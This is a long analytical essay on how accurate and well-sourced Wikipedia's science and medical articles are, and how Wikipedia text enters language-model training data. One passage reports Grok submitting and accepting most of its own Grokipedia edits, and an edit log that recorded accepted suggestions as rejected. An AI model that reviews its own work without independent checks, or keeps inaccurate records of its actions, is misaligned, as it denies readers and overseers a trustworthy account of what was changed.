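| Do the cited sources support it? | The article correctly says that the remedy doesn't work, but the footnote leads to a paper about a different plant |
| Does the article convey the right degree of expert agreement? | The article states as fact that the remedy doesn't work, while specialists are still divided |

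An article can be accurate and carefully sourced but still misrepresent how widely a view is held. If a minority view fills half the article, for example, readers may think that half the field holds it.

### Wikipedia and Britannica

The best-known study of Wikipedia's accuracy compared its science articles with those on Encyclopædia Britannica's website. Jim Giles reported the results in Nature in December 2005. The journal's news staff sent experts 50 pairs of articles, without telling them which encyclopedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. They also found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Wikipedia's article on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had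 the most errors, 19 to Britannica's 8. One of Wikipedia's errors was calling him the 14th child in his family, when he was the 13th.

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called for a full retraction of Nature's study. It pointed out that one reviewer who complained of omissions had received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. Another had received passages that Nature's staff had combined from two articles. The staff had also accepted the reviewers' corrections without checking them, including one for a supposed misspelling that Britannica said was the correct name of an Italian town. Britannica also argued that the headline should not have said Wikipedia "comes close" when Wikipedia had a third more errors.

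Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. It admitted that it hadn't checked the reviewers' claims, but said the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both equally. It had used excerpts from both to make the lengths comparable. It also noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

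Nature's reply is a good defence against the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't show that the totals are accurate. If 40 of the complaints about each encyclopedia were mistaken, the true counts would be 122 for Wikipedia and 83 for Britannica, and Wikipedia would have 47% more errors instead of 32% more.

One of the disputed errors came from a reviewer who wanted "early *Homo sapiens*" changed to "*Homo heidelbergensis*" in an article on early stone tools. According to Encyclopædia Britannica, many specialists make that distinction and many do not. If so, Nature counted one side of an open dispute as an error. Nature used one reviewer per subject, so the comparison couldn't show how many other specialists would have made the same complaint. Giles mentions that information scientists had criticised Wikipedia for giving controversial theories undue prominence, but the comparison didn't measure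 this separately.

The result is also old. The study predates both the fringe-theory guideline and MEDRS, so it can't show how well either works.

### Two very different results for medicine

In 2014, Hasty and colleagues published a study of Wikipedia articles on ten of the costliest medical conditions in the United States. Two reviewers independently listed every factual assertion in each article and looked for a peer-reviewed source from the previous five years that confirmed or contradicted it. Comstock, in *Study finds many errors on Wikipedia articles for most costly diseases*, reports that they first searched UpToDate, a reference service for doctors, then the search engines PubMed and Google Scholar. According to Health Imaging, all ten articles except the one on concussion differed significantly from the literature.

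The press coverage was harsh. Scientific American wrote that Wikipedia could be "shockingly wrong", and eWeek ran the headline *Wikipedia Articles on Medical Conditions Riddled With Errors*. Hasty and colleagues wrote that "it can be argued" that the mismatches were factual errors, and concluded that their results "cast serious doubt" on Wikipedia's authority as a medical reference. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small.

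Several letters to the journal criticised the method. Fraser, in *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature*, objected that the researchers had no firm criteria for choosing articles, using lung cancer to represent all cancer, for example, and depression to represent all mental disorders. They had also let the reviewers choose the papers that served as the standard. In a second letter under the same title, Leo and Lacasse (2014) doubted that third-year residents without specific expertise could judge complex claims by looking them up. A third letter under that title reanalysed the data and calculated 78% agreement (95% confidence interval 72 to 85%). It concluded that Wikipedia was "not a bad online source", but no replacement for the medical literature in patient care.

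Peer-reviewed papers also contradict one another. If a Wikipedia article followed a good review paper and the reviewer happened to find a weaker paper that disagreed, the mismatch would count against Wikipedia. The reviewers looked for their own sources instead of following the article's footnotes, so the study doesn't answer the second question.

Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, reported 99.7% accuracy. They took 100 drugs from a list for medical students in Munich and collected statements from two standard German textbooks about each drug's uses, mechanism, side effects, contraindications and passage through the body. They then searched German Wikipedia for the statements that appeared in both books. They did the same for 50 drugs with two English-language textbooks and English Wikipedia.

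The two editions were similarly accurate, but the English articles were more complete, with 93.1% of the textbook statements compared with 83.8% in the German ones. Six lecturers rated the 224 statements missing from German Wikipedia and judged 84 of them relevant to a basic course. The paper defines accuracy as correct statements divided by all the textbook statements, which can't produce the reported 99.7% when 16% of the statements are missing. The figure makes sense only as a share of the statements that Wikipedia included.

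Much of the gap between 78% and 99.7% comes from what the researchers chose to check. Hasty's reviewers checked every assertion, including details that good sources may disagree on. Kräenbring and colleagues checked only points that two textbooks agreed on, which leaves out most of what is new or contested. A drug article could contain false sentences about recent research and still get a perfect score. Both results could be roughly right, with Wikipedia very reliable on basic pharmacology and less so on everything else.

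Later reviews haven't produced a single figure either. Smith (2020), in *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts*, carried out a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject with looser criteria than a systematic review. Of the 89 studies she included, 47 assessed quality, and their findings on reliability were "varied at best". Some had compared Wikipedia with professional clinical tools, which should be expected to differ from a general encyclopedia. Smith considers it impossible to call Wikipedia's medical content good or bad as a whole. (She also writes that nobody had challenged the Nature comparison, which overlooks Britannica's rebuttal.)

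Smith adds that because Wikipedia keeps changing, any evaluation of it may be out of date by the time it is published. This is a problem for people who read the live site, but it matters less for judging a language model trained on a version from about the same date as the one evaluated.

According to Smith's review, about 69% of the articles cited in Wikipedia's health content are reviews, the type of source that the MEDRS guideline recommends. This suggests that the guideline influences which sources editors cite, though it doesn't show that the cited reviews support the claims in the text.

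Wikipedia also has far more medical content than anyone has checked by hand. *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia*, a 2024 analysis, reports more than 45,000 medical articles in English, with nearly 1.8 billion views a year.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Language models allow much larger checks. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues used them to look for statements in Wikipedia that contradict something elsewhere in the encyclopedia (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025). This partly tests the first question, since two contradictory statements can't both be true.

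The CLAIRE system checks atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. For each claim, it searches Wikipedia's text and tables for passages that might conflict with it. A language model reads the results and can search again, work out which of two people with the same name a passage refers to, or get an explanation of a technical term. It then scores the likelihood of a contradiction from 0 to 1, and a person examines the likely cases.

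Semnani and colleagues drew 700 claims at random from a snapshot of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0%). The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because people checked only the flagged claims, and CLAIRE may have missed other contradictions. Because of sampling error, "at least 1.6%" would be a safer reading than "at least 3.3%".

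The human check was essential because nearly half of the flags were false alarms. The team also built a test set of 478 harder claims, which people labelled after reading the evidence CLAIRE gathered. Given one contradicted claim and one consistent claim from this set, CLAIRE ranked the contradicted one more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The errors were often mundane. Of all 331 contradictions the team collected, 55% involved numbers, and 23% were numbers that differed by only one unit. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer implied that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gives his birth year as 1902, which would make him 34. Some of these contradictions also appear in benchmarks built from Wikipedia.

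The team also reports rates of potential contradictions by subject, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. These rates include contradictions that nobody confirmed, and even the lowest is above the confirmed rate for the whole sample. They may show which subjects have more problems, but not how many errors each contains.

The 3.3% figure measures contradictions, so the share of Wikipedia that is false could be lower or higher. When two statements conflict, the sampled one may be correct. An error also causes no contradiction if every article repeats it or no other article mentions the subject. For example, CLAIRE would not have detected a mistaken view of a treatment that editors had adopted throughout Wikipedia.

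The method is even less suited to the third question. Semnani and colleagues count it as a false alarm when CLAIRE flags a difference between scholarly interpretations, because apparent contradictions about scientific classification may reflect an evolving consensus. That is sensible for a tool that finds factual errors, but someone studying how Wikipedia describes expert agreement would want to look at those cases, such as the varying statements of consensus in the article on the laboratory-leak theory.

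### Whether the sources support the text

Wikipedia's verifiability policy concerns the second question. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, using 1,485 biographies. They split the text into nearly 50,000 claims from leads and 100,000 from the rest of the articles (the body). A language model (GPT-4o-mini) looked for support for each lead claim in the article's body, and for each body claim in the cited sources that were freely available online. It picked out up to three sentences of evidence per claim and scored the claim from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported).

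The model found no support in the body for 19.3% of lead claims, and none in the available sources for 26.5% of body claims. Many of the unsupported lead claims gave dates and places of birth or death that appeared nowhere else in the article. The researchers couldn't trace 82% of lead claims through the body to a source, mostly because the supporting sentences in the body had no citations.

These numbers make Wikipedia's sourcing look worse than it is. Editors often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, so a sentence without a footnote may still have a source. Many articles also rely on printed books and paywalled publications, which the researchers couldn't check at scale. "Unsupported" therefore means that the model found no evidence in the text it had, and many of those claims are presumably true.

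Judging support is also difficult for people. In a pilot, three of the researchers annotated 160 body claims and no lead claims, with two of them judging each claim. Their agreement was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Adding the model's judgments raised this to 0.65, so the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human annotator, but another team could easily have arrived at a figure quite different from 26.5%.

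Walden and colleagues chose biographies because they contain many straightforward, uncontroversial facts. Science articles could do better because editors police their sources more strictly, or worse because a sentence such as "most specialists disagree" is harder to match to a source than a date of birth. The 26.5% is therefore not a reliable estimate for Wikipedia's articles on vaccines or climate change.

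### Citations to retracted papers

A source can support a sentence and still be unreliable because a journal has since retracted it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on 900 pages of English Wikipedia. In 336 cases, the editor who added the citation had mentioned the retraction in the text. The other 845, or 71.6%, needed repair. Editors had added 608 of those before the retraction and 237 afterwards without a warning.

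By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations to retracted papers and added a warning to the text for 103. The remaining 278, about a third, were uncorrected. Shi and colleagues estimate that the median time between a page first citing a retracted paper and the correction was 1,344 days, or 3.7 years, after accounting for citations that were still uncorrected.

The median delay was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. The long delay in health is surprising because MEDRS is the strictest of Wikipedia's sourcing rules, but it mainly covers what editors should cite when they write a sentence. It doesn't ensure that anyone will check years later whether a journal has withdrawn the source.

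However, Shi and colleagues count a citation of a retracted paper as corrected only when somebody changes the article's text, because many readers never look at the references. A program called RetractionBot marks retracted papers in the reference list, and it had flagged 59% of the citations in the timing analysis at some point, but these flags don't count as corrections. A language model given a paragraph without its reference list would not receive the bot's warning either. Editors tended to repair citations sooner once the bot had flagged them, and later if other researchers had cited the retracted paper heavily.

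Retracted papers are a tiny part of Wikipedia's scientific sourcing. In a separate dataset, the researchers counted 538 of them among about 1.6 million cited papers, or roughly one in 3,000. They also found that Wikipedia cited 2.2% of all retracted health papers but only 0.64% of unretracted ones, which they regard as a sign of vulnerability. Some of the difference is probably innocent, because notorious papers attract attention and an article on vaccines and autism has good reason to cite Wakefield's retracted paper.

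A retraction doesn't make the Wikipedia sentence that cites the paper false, because other research may support it. The study therefore shows how slowly citations to retracted papers are removed, but not how many false claims those papers left in articles.

### Evidence on the degree of agreement

None of these studies measures whether Wikipedia conveys the right degree of expert agreement. The closest evidence comes from work with other aims. Steinsson scored how firmly articles reject fringe views, and Vickers and colleagues surveyed scientists, but neither compared Wikipedia's articles with experts' survey answers. Researchers who compared websites' coverage of vaccines and autism in 2015 found Wikipedia's articles broadly pro-vaccine, which matches the side experts take, but they did not measure whether the articles conveyed how strongly experts agree.

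Wikipedia's wording on genetically modified food, homeopathy and vaccines fits the surveys or reviews reasonably well, which is encouraging. But these are famous disputes that many editors watch, so they can't show how Wikipedia handles a disagreement among 200 specialists in soil chemistry.

A direct study would have to measure separately what specialists think and what readers of the article believe specialists think. Researchers could draw about 50 claims at random from science articles, including some from pages with high controversy scores. They should also take some claims from recent reviews, since a sample drawn only from Wikipedia would miss views that editors had left out. They would save a copy of each article on the day the survey opened.

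They would then ask specialists whether they accept each claim. The experience of Vickers and colleagues suggests that the researchers should include an uncontroversial claim as a baseline and try more than one wording. They would also need to decide in advance who counts as a specialist. On the origin of SARS-CoV-2, virologists and experts on laboratory safety might answer differently, so it would be better to report each group's answers separately. With 100 answers per claim, the margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a united field from a divided one, but not 90% agreement from 95%.

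Meanwhile, ordinary readers who hadn't seen the survey would read the article and estimate how many specialists accept the claim. If specialists' agreement was 80% and the readers' average estimate was 97%, the article would overstate agreement by 17 points. Some readers should get the whole article and others a single sentence, because a chatbot may have received only one sentence. A control group should guess without reading anything, to show how much of the estimate comes from what people already believed. The researchers should report overstatements and understatements separately, because they could cancel out in an average. They could also repeat the test with articles from Britannica or the AI-written Grokipedia, hiding the source as Nature did, to compare them with Wikipedia.

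Such a study would be expensive but feasible. It would need 5,000 answers, 100 for each of 50 claims. Even if each specialist judged only one claim and two-thirds ignored the invitation, the researchers would need to contact about 15,000 people, fewer than Vickers and colleagues contacted about a single statement.

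## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia without Wikipedia's sourcing rules

Studies of Wikipedia's accuracy can't show how much its rules contribute, because no version of Wikipedia exists without them. The closest thing is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched on 27 October 2025. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles and adapted many of them from Wikipedia. Grok doesn't have to follow MEDRS, due weight or the fringe-theory guideline, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how sources and wording change when those rules don't apply.

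### How Grok writes and corrects articles

Musk said that Grok produced Grokipedia's first articles by processing a million of Wikipedia's most popular entries, then changing them and adding material from elsewhere on the internet (Espinosa Wang, 2026, *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*).

The company hasn't published the details. *LLMpedia* (2026) examined articles from February 2026 and found signs that Grok retrieves documents while writing. One article still contained traces of the model's calls to outside tools, and others mixed up people, such as a politician and a basketball player.

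Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found the same kind of mistake. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) describes one Grokipedia entry that credits him with the career of a baseball player of the same name. A second entry is about the right man, but he counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Wikipedia's article on him has about 700 words and no errors, while at Grokipedia's rate it would have about four. Adair checked a single biography carefully, so his count is little evidence about articles on medicine.

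Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia through a form but can't edit it themselves. Grok accepts or rejects each suggestion. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok had begun to submit more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. A model reviewing its own suggestions is more likely to miss the same error twice than two different Wikipedia editors are.

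Grokipedia also stopped reviewing suggested edits for months without announcing it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decisions after late April. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the article text. The public edit log was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite on 14 March, it listed some accepted suggestions as rejected, even though the articles appeared to include them.

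Grok started updating articles again in September 2026, and version 0.3 followed on 30 September, according to ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026). The recovery was uneven at first. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* reports that Grok accepted a test suggestion to add a video game's release date, but had not checked the Honolulu article's sources for about seven months. In November, Adair still found that articles were often out of date.

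### How much of the text comes from Wikipedia

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the entire site, within three days of its launch. They compared them with a copy of English Wikipedia from 28 October 2025. They found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles had a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia.

To measure similarity, the researchers cut every article into short overlapping passages and used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They matched Grokipedia's passages with the most similar ones in the corresponding Wikipedia article. Identical passages score 1. The average score was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without it. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text, including a sentence about an Indian power station that reproduced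 Wikipedia's typo, "Commissioned on 1996".

These scores aren't the share of words that Grok kept. They can also miss small changes that matter a great deal. If Grok changed "there is no evidence of a link" to "there is little evidence of a link", the score might barely change, but the sentence would make a different claim about the evidence.

Grok rewrote some subjects much more than others. Triedman and Mantzarlis matched 2,056 Grokipedia articles to Wikipedia's list of controversial topics. These articles had an average similarity to Wikipedia's versions of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles, and 93% of them had no notice. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, most of those on biology, computing and technology had the notice, while most of those on politics, history and religion didn't. Much of Grokipedia's uncontroversial science was therefore Wikipedia's text at launch, so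 agreement between the two encyclopedias on such a subject is not independent confirmation.

PolitiFact found Grokipedia entries that were nearly identical to Wikipedia's except that references were wrong or missing. Readers of these entries get the wording that Wikipedia's editors chose but can't check it as they could on Wikipedia.

More recent Grokipedia articles appear to depend less on Wikipedia's text, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), whose revised version uses data from September 2026. The paper also summarises a large comparison by Mohammadi and Yasseri, in which about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled Wikipedia's and Grok had substantially rewritten the rest. An earlier study by Yasseri, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), found that Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's, with a less varied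 vocabulary and fewer references per word.

### What changes in the sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the sources cited in Grokipedia and Wikipedia against Wikipedia's perennial sources list and a separate set of quality scores that combines several expert ratings of news sites.

| Measure at launch | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
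| Citations to sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites with an independent quality score of 0.6 or more (out of 1) | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Wikipedia's editors wrote the list and try to follow it, so the measure in the first four rows favours Wikipedia. The independent scores show a smaller gap in the same direction, which makes the finding more convincing. Most citations in both encyclopedias have no rating on either measure.

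The figures per article also exaggerate the difference. Grokipedia's articles had about twice as many citations as Wikipedia's, which gave each more chances to include a blacklisted source. As a share of all citations, blacklisted sources were nearly four times as common as on Wikipedia, compared with nine times when counted per article. They made up only about one in a thousand of Grokipedia's citations.

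The problem was worst on controversial subjects, where 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source. The figure for Wikipedia was 2.0%, according to DiResta in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a possible conflict of interest, but the researchers published their data and code for others to check.

Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 1,050 links to conversations between users of X and the Grok chatbot. In Grokipedia's article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, one such link is cited for a sentence about his time as prime minister. The conversation began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Wikipedia bans citing its own articles partly to prevent this kind of circularity.

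A year later, Mehdizadeh and colleagues looked at the types of sources instead of their ratings. They chose 1,000 subjects from Wikipedia's most frequently revised articles and used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. Wikipedia had 34.0 citations per 1,000 words and Grokipedia had 21.8. Academic works made up roughly 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to user-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

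The difference was smaller in the 73 articles on science, technology, engineering and medicine. Academic works made up an average of 35% of an article's citations on Wikipedia and 25% on Grokipedia, while company publications made up 11% and 19%. This would be expected if Wikipedia's preference for scholarly sources affects its citations. But a small trial and a systematic review both count as academic here, so the figures don't show whether Grok follows anything like the MEDRS ranking of evidence.

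The launch study seems to contradict this, because 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic and only two of Wikipedia's were. The results probably differ because the studies classified sources differently. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work itself, while Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, so a scholarly book on Google Books didn't count as academic. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. The two studies also covered different articles at different times.

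The exact percentages are uncertain because the sorting was imperfect. A second model disagreed with the first on 18% of a test sample, and two people who judged 50 of those disputed citations agreed on only 30% of them. But sorting errors could explain the whole gap in academic sources only if they affected the two encyclopedias very differently.

### What changes in contested articles

The opening sentences of their articles on gender show how differently Wikipedia and Grokipedia can define a disputed subject. On 28 October 2025, the day after Grokipedia's launch, Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025) repeated the Washington Post's comparison of these sentences.

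| | Opening sentence, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Gender is the set of social, psychological, cultural and behavioural aspects of being a man, a woman or a third gender |
| Grokipedia | Gender is the binary classification of people as male or female on the basis of biological sex |

Both sentences state their claims as fact. On Wikipedia, that wording is a rough sign that experts agree, but xAI has published no rule for when Grok should use it, so on Grokipedia it is little evidence of what experts think. The disagreement here is also mostly about what a word means. An editor could learn how researchers use the word from reference works, but not from an experiment.

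The claim that vaccines cause autism is a better test because there are good reviews of the evidence to compare the articles with. DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, said in November 2025 that Grokipedia's entry left unclear whether vaccines cause autism and gave prominence to discredited researchers with retracted papers. She called Grokipedia a "teach the controversy" encyclopedia, the same phrase Steinsson uses for the second step of his scale. In November 2026, Wikipedia's article stated as fact that vaccines do not cause autism.

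MEDRS bans using primary studies to rebut reviews, which would explain much of that difference. But DiResta describes the entry without quoting it, and she had a complaint against the site because it had published false claims about her research team. The entry may also have changed in the mass rewrite of March 2026.

Other examples involve claims that would be hard to include under Wikipedia's rules. Espinosa Wang mentions Wired magazine's finding that one entry blamed pornography for helping to spread AIDS, a claim that MEDRS would cover on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths among associates of Bill and Hillary Clinton, cited the conspiracy website InfoWars twice without mentioning its reputation.

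Critics picked these articles for their problems, so the articles can't show how often Grokipedia misstates medical evidence. The systematic comparisons of wording mostly concern politics. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared biographies of 1,162 politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. On average, Grokipedia's versions placed Republicans further to the right than Wikipedia's did, and Democrats in the same position. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four language models rated articles about members of governments for neutrality, and rated more of Grokipedia's than Wikipedia's as biased. Neither result can be assumed to hold for vaccines or geology, where Grok may change less.

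### The case for another standard

Musk says he wants to remove propaganda and create a more objective source than Wikipedia, which he believes left-wing activists have captured. David Sacks, an investor and ally of Donald Trump, has made the same complaint and says the bias spreads because AI developers trust Wikipedia as training material. Quillette's *AI and the Wiki Wars* (2026) calls Wikipedia a "knowledge monopoly". Even someone who accepts Wikipedia's science articles might reasonably want fewer readers and models to depend on one group of volunteers.

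Adair dislikes Grokipedia's writing but thinks the encyclopedia shows that AI can find useful details and add balance. Wikipedia's article on him contains no criticism of his work and emphasises some trivial events. In medicine, a different sourcing standard could also let an encyclopedia report early trials of new treatments, with suitable warnings, before any review exists.

That argument supports having a second standard, but Grokipedia has not published one. Anyone who thinks Wikipedia's editors have misjudged a newspaper can read their reasons and dispute them. Grok's reasons for preferring one source to another are mostly hidden, so its critics have less to challenge. According to DiResta, Sanger wants Wikipedia to allow parallel articles with declared viewpoints. Grokipedia instead gives a single account, and its entry on gender defined the term without naming a viewpoint.

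### Why the comparison can't isolate the rules

Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia in more than its sourcing rules. A language model writes its articles and can confuse two people with the same name whatever sourcing rules it follows. Grok also reviews its own suggestions, and Musk set out to correct what he saw as Wikipedia's bias. If Grokipedia's article on a vaccine is more sympathetic to the vaccine's critics than Wikipedia's, any of these differences could be the reason.

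Grokipedia also still partly reflects Wikipedia's rules, because Grok started with text that editors had written under them. It rewrote controversial subjects most. The comparison may therefore understate the rules' effect on ordinary science, and on contested subjects it may mix that effect with the effect of Musk's aims.

Wikipedia has also changed in response to Grokipedia, so it is a poor control group. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart received more human editing after Grokipedia's launch. The increase was larger where the two versions differed more.

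A cleaner experiment would give one model the same subjects and search results twice, adding MEDRS and the fringe-theory guideline to its instructions only the second time. Specialists could then judge both versions without knowing which was which. This would measure the effect of the written rules, but not of the volunteers who argue over how to apply them. The Croatian edition's problems suggest that those volunteers matter, since it had the same core rules as the English edition.

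## How Wikipedia's wording enters a model through training data

Grok produced Grokipedia by rewriting Wikipedia's articles one at a time. Most language models are pretrained on the same articles, along with trillions of words from elsewhere. The text reaches them by four routes. Developers add Wikipedia as a named source, other websites copy it, filters favour web pages that resemble it or that it cites, and other models turn it into new training text. Some developers of open models document these routes well. There is much less evidence about what a model learns from the text, especially what it learns about how settled a claim is.

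### Wikipedia as a named source

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English Wikipedia contains three or four billion tokens, while a web crawl can contain trillions. Early developers made up for the difference in size by training their models on Wikipedia several times.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which describes OpenAI's GPT-3, shows how heavily OpenAI weighted Wikipedia in training. Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens in GPT-3's five sources, or 0.6%. Sampling in proportion to size would have given it about 1.8 billion of the 300 billion tokens in the training run. OpenAI instead gave it a weight of 3%, or 9 billion tokens, which is five times as much. The model therefore went through Wikipedia at least three times (3.4 by the paper's more precise figure, since the 3% weight is rounded). It got through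 less than half of the filtered web crawl, so a sentence from Wikipedia came up nearly eight times as often as one from the crawl.

Other early developers did much the same. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) explains that DeepMind set Wikipedia's share of the training data for its Gopher model so that the model would be trained on all of it. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta model trained on summer 2022 copies of Wikipedia in 20 languages. Meta removed hyperlinks, comments and formatting from the articles. This kind of cleaning usually removes the footnotes too, so a model can't learn which sentences cite a medical review and which cite a newspaper.

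Wikipedia's share of training data varies more in current practice. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that Wikipedia made up a large share of the data in a later phase of training, partly to keep the multilingual model's languages balanced. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a tiny share. *UltraBERT* (2026) reports a share in between, but for a model that analyses text, not a chatbot.

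| Model | Training the figures cover | Wikipedia's share | Average passes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Whole run | 3% | 3.4 |
| Gopher (2021) | Whole run | 2% | At least 1 |
| LLaMA (2023) | Whole run | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Salamandra (2025) | A later phase of 315 billion tokens | 8.38% | Not given |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Main phase of 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| UltraBERT (2026) | Whole run | 0.5% | 2.33 |

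Olmo 3's developers gave Wikipedia no extra weight in the main training phase. Together with the textbook site Wikibooks, it made up 0.04% of both the text they collected and the text they used. By contrast, they repeated the best web pages up to seven times. They reasoned that a small source may have little effect among trillions of tokens, and that such sources are better saved for a later stage.

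The timing of Wikipedia text in training could matter as much as the amount. *Olmo 3* cites research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the chip company NVIDIA pretrained its model in two phases and relied mainly on high-quality datasets, such as Wikipedia, in the second. Wikipedia could therefore be a small share of all the training data but a large share of the data that the model retains best. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), however, reports that academic and wiki text together fell from 8.0% of the first phase to 6.4% of the second for a model called Soofi S.

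For many models, nobody outside the company can do these calculations. Soofi S's developers list every source they used, but they say developers commonly publish only a total token count. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups encyclopedias with news and articles in an "Etc." row. Lane Becker, president of the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial subsidiary, told IBM Think that every language model uses Wikipedia and would work much worse without it. The first claim is plausible, but Becker gave no data for the second, and the subsidiary sells AI companies access to Wikipedia's content.

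### Copies on other sites

The share of training data that a developer reports for Wikipedia doesn't include Wikipedia text on other websites, such as Grokipedia and the many sites that republish or quote it.

Developers remove many of these copies. Olmo 3's developers began with 38.7 billion web pages and deleted exact duplicates, which left 12.8 billion. They then looked for near-identical pages, such as an article that several sites had published under different headers, and kept only the most recently collected version of each. Finally, they searched the remaining pages for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words.

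A sentence about scientific consensus is usually much shorter than that. If a hundred websites quote Wikipedia's sentence on genetically modified food in otherwise different pages, all hundred quotations could remain in the training data. The model would then be trained on the sentence far more often than one would expect from Wikipedia's share of the data.

The copies can also differ. Olmo 3's version of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, but its web pages run to the end of 2024. If editors reworded a sentence in between, the model could learn the old wording from the 2023 version and the new wording from a site that had copied the revised article.

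### Filters modelled on Wikipedia

Most of a web crawl is of little use for training, so developers filter it. Several early filters used Wikipedia as the example of good text. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training dataset, the CCNet software uses a simple language model to score how closely a page's text resembles Wikipedia's.

Touvron and colleagues used CCNet and added a second filter. They trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random web pages, and discarded every page the classifier did not group with the cited ones. The remaining pages made up 67% of LLaMA's training text, about 15 times as much as Wikipedia itself. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes a similar imbalance in a replica of a smaller GPT-3 model. The replica's training data included 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia and 292 gigabytes of web pages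 chosen to match Wikipedia's style.

Neither filter checks whether a page's claims are true. The style filter could accept a page that promotes homeopathy in encyclopedic prose and reject a toxicologist's chatty blog. Selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia's cited sources comes closer to using the editors' judgment, because sourcing rules influence what they cite, but the classifier learns only what cited pages tend to look like. Editors also cite supporters of fringe ideas to show what those supporters believe, and the classifier gets no label that distinguishes these citations from the rest.

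This route may matter less now. Olmo 3's developers trained their quality classifier on chatbot conversations and answers to people's questions, with no examples from Wikipedia. But some researchers still use the older approach in another form. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) lists a small training mixture that is 6.0% Wikipedia and 7.4% "Wikiref", a separate source whose name suggests pages that Wikipedia cites.

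### Text that other models write from Wikipedia

Developers increasingly use one model to write training text for another. Olmo 3's developers used Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write reading-comprehension questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages. The 100-billion-token stage after the main phase included 3.0 billion tokens of this material, more than the 2.5 billion tokens of original Wikipedia text in the main phase. In a small trial, adding this material raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points compared with web pages alone, with most of the gain in reading comprehension.

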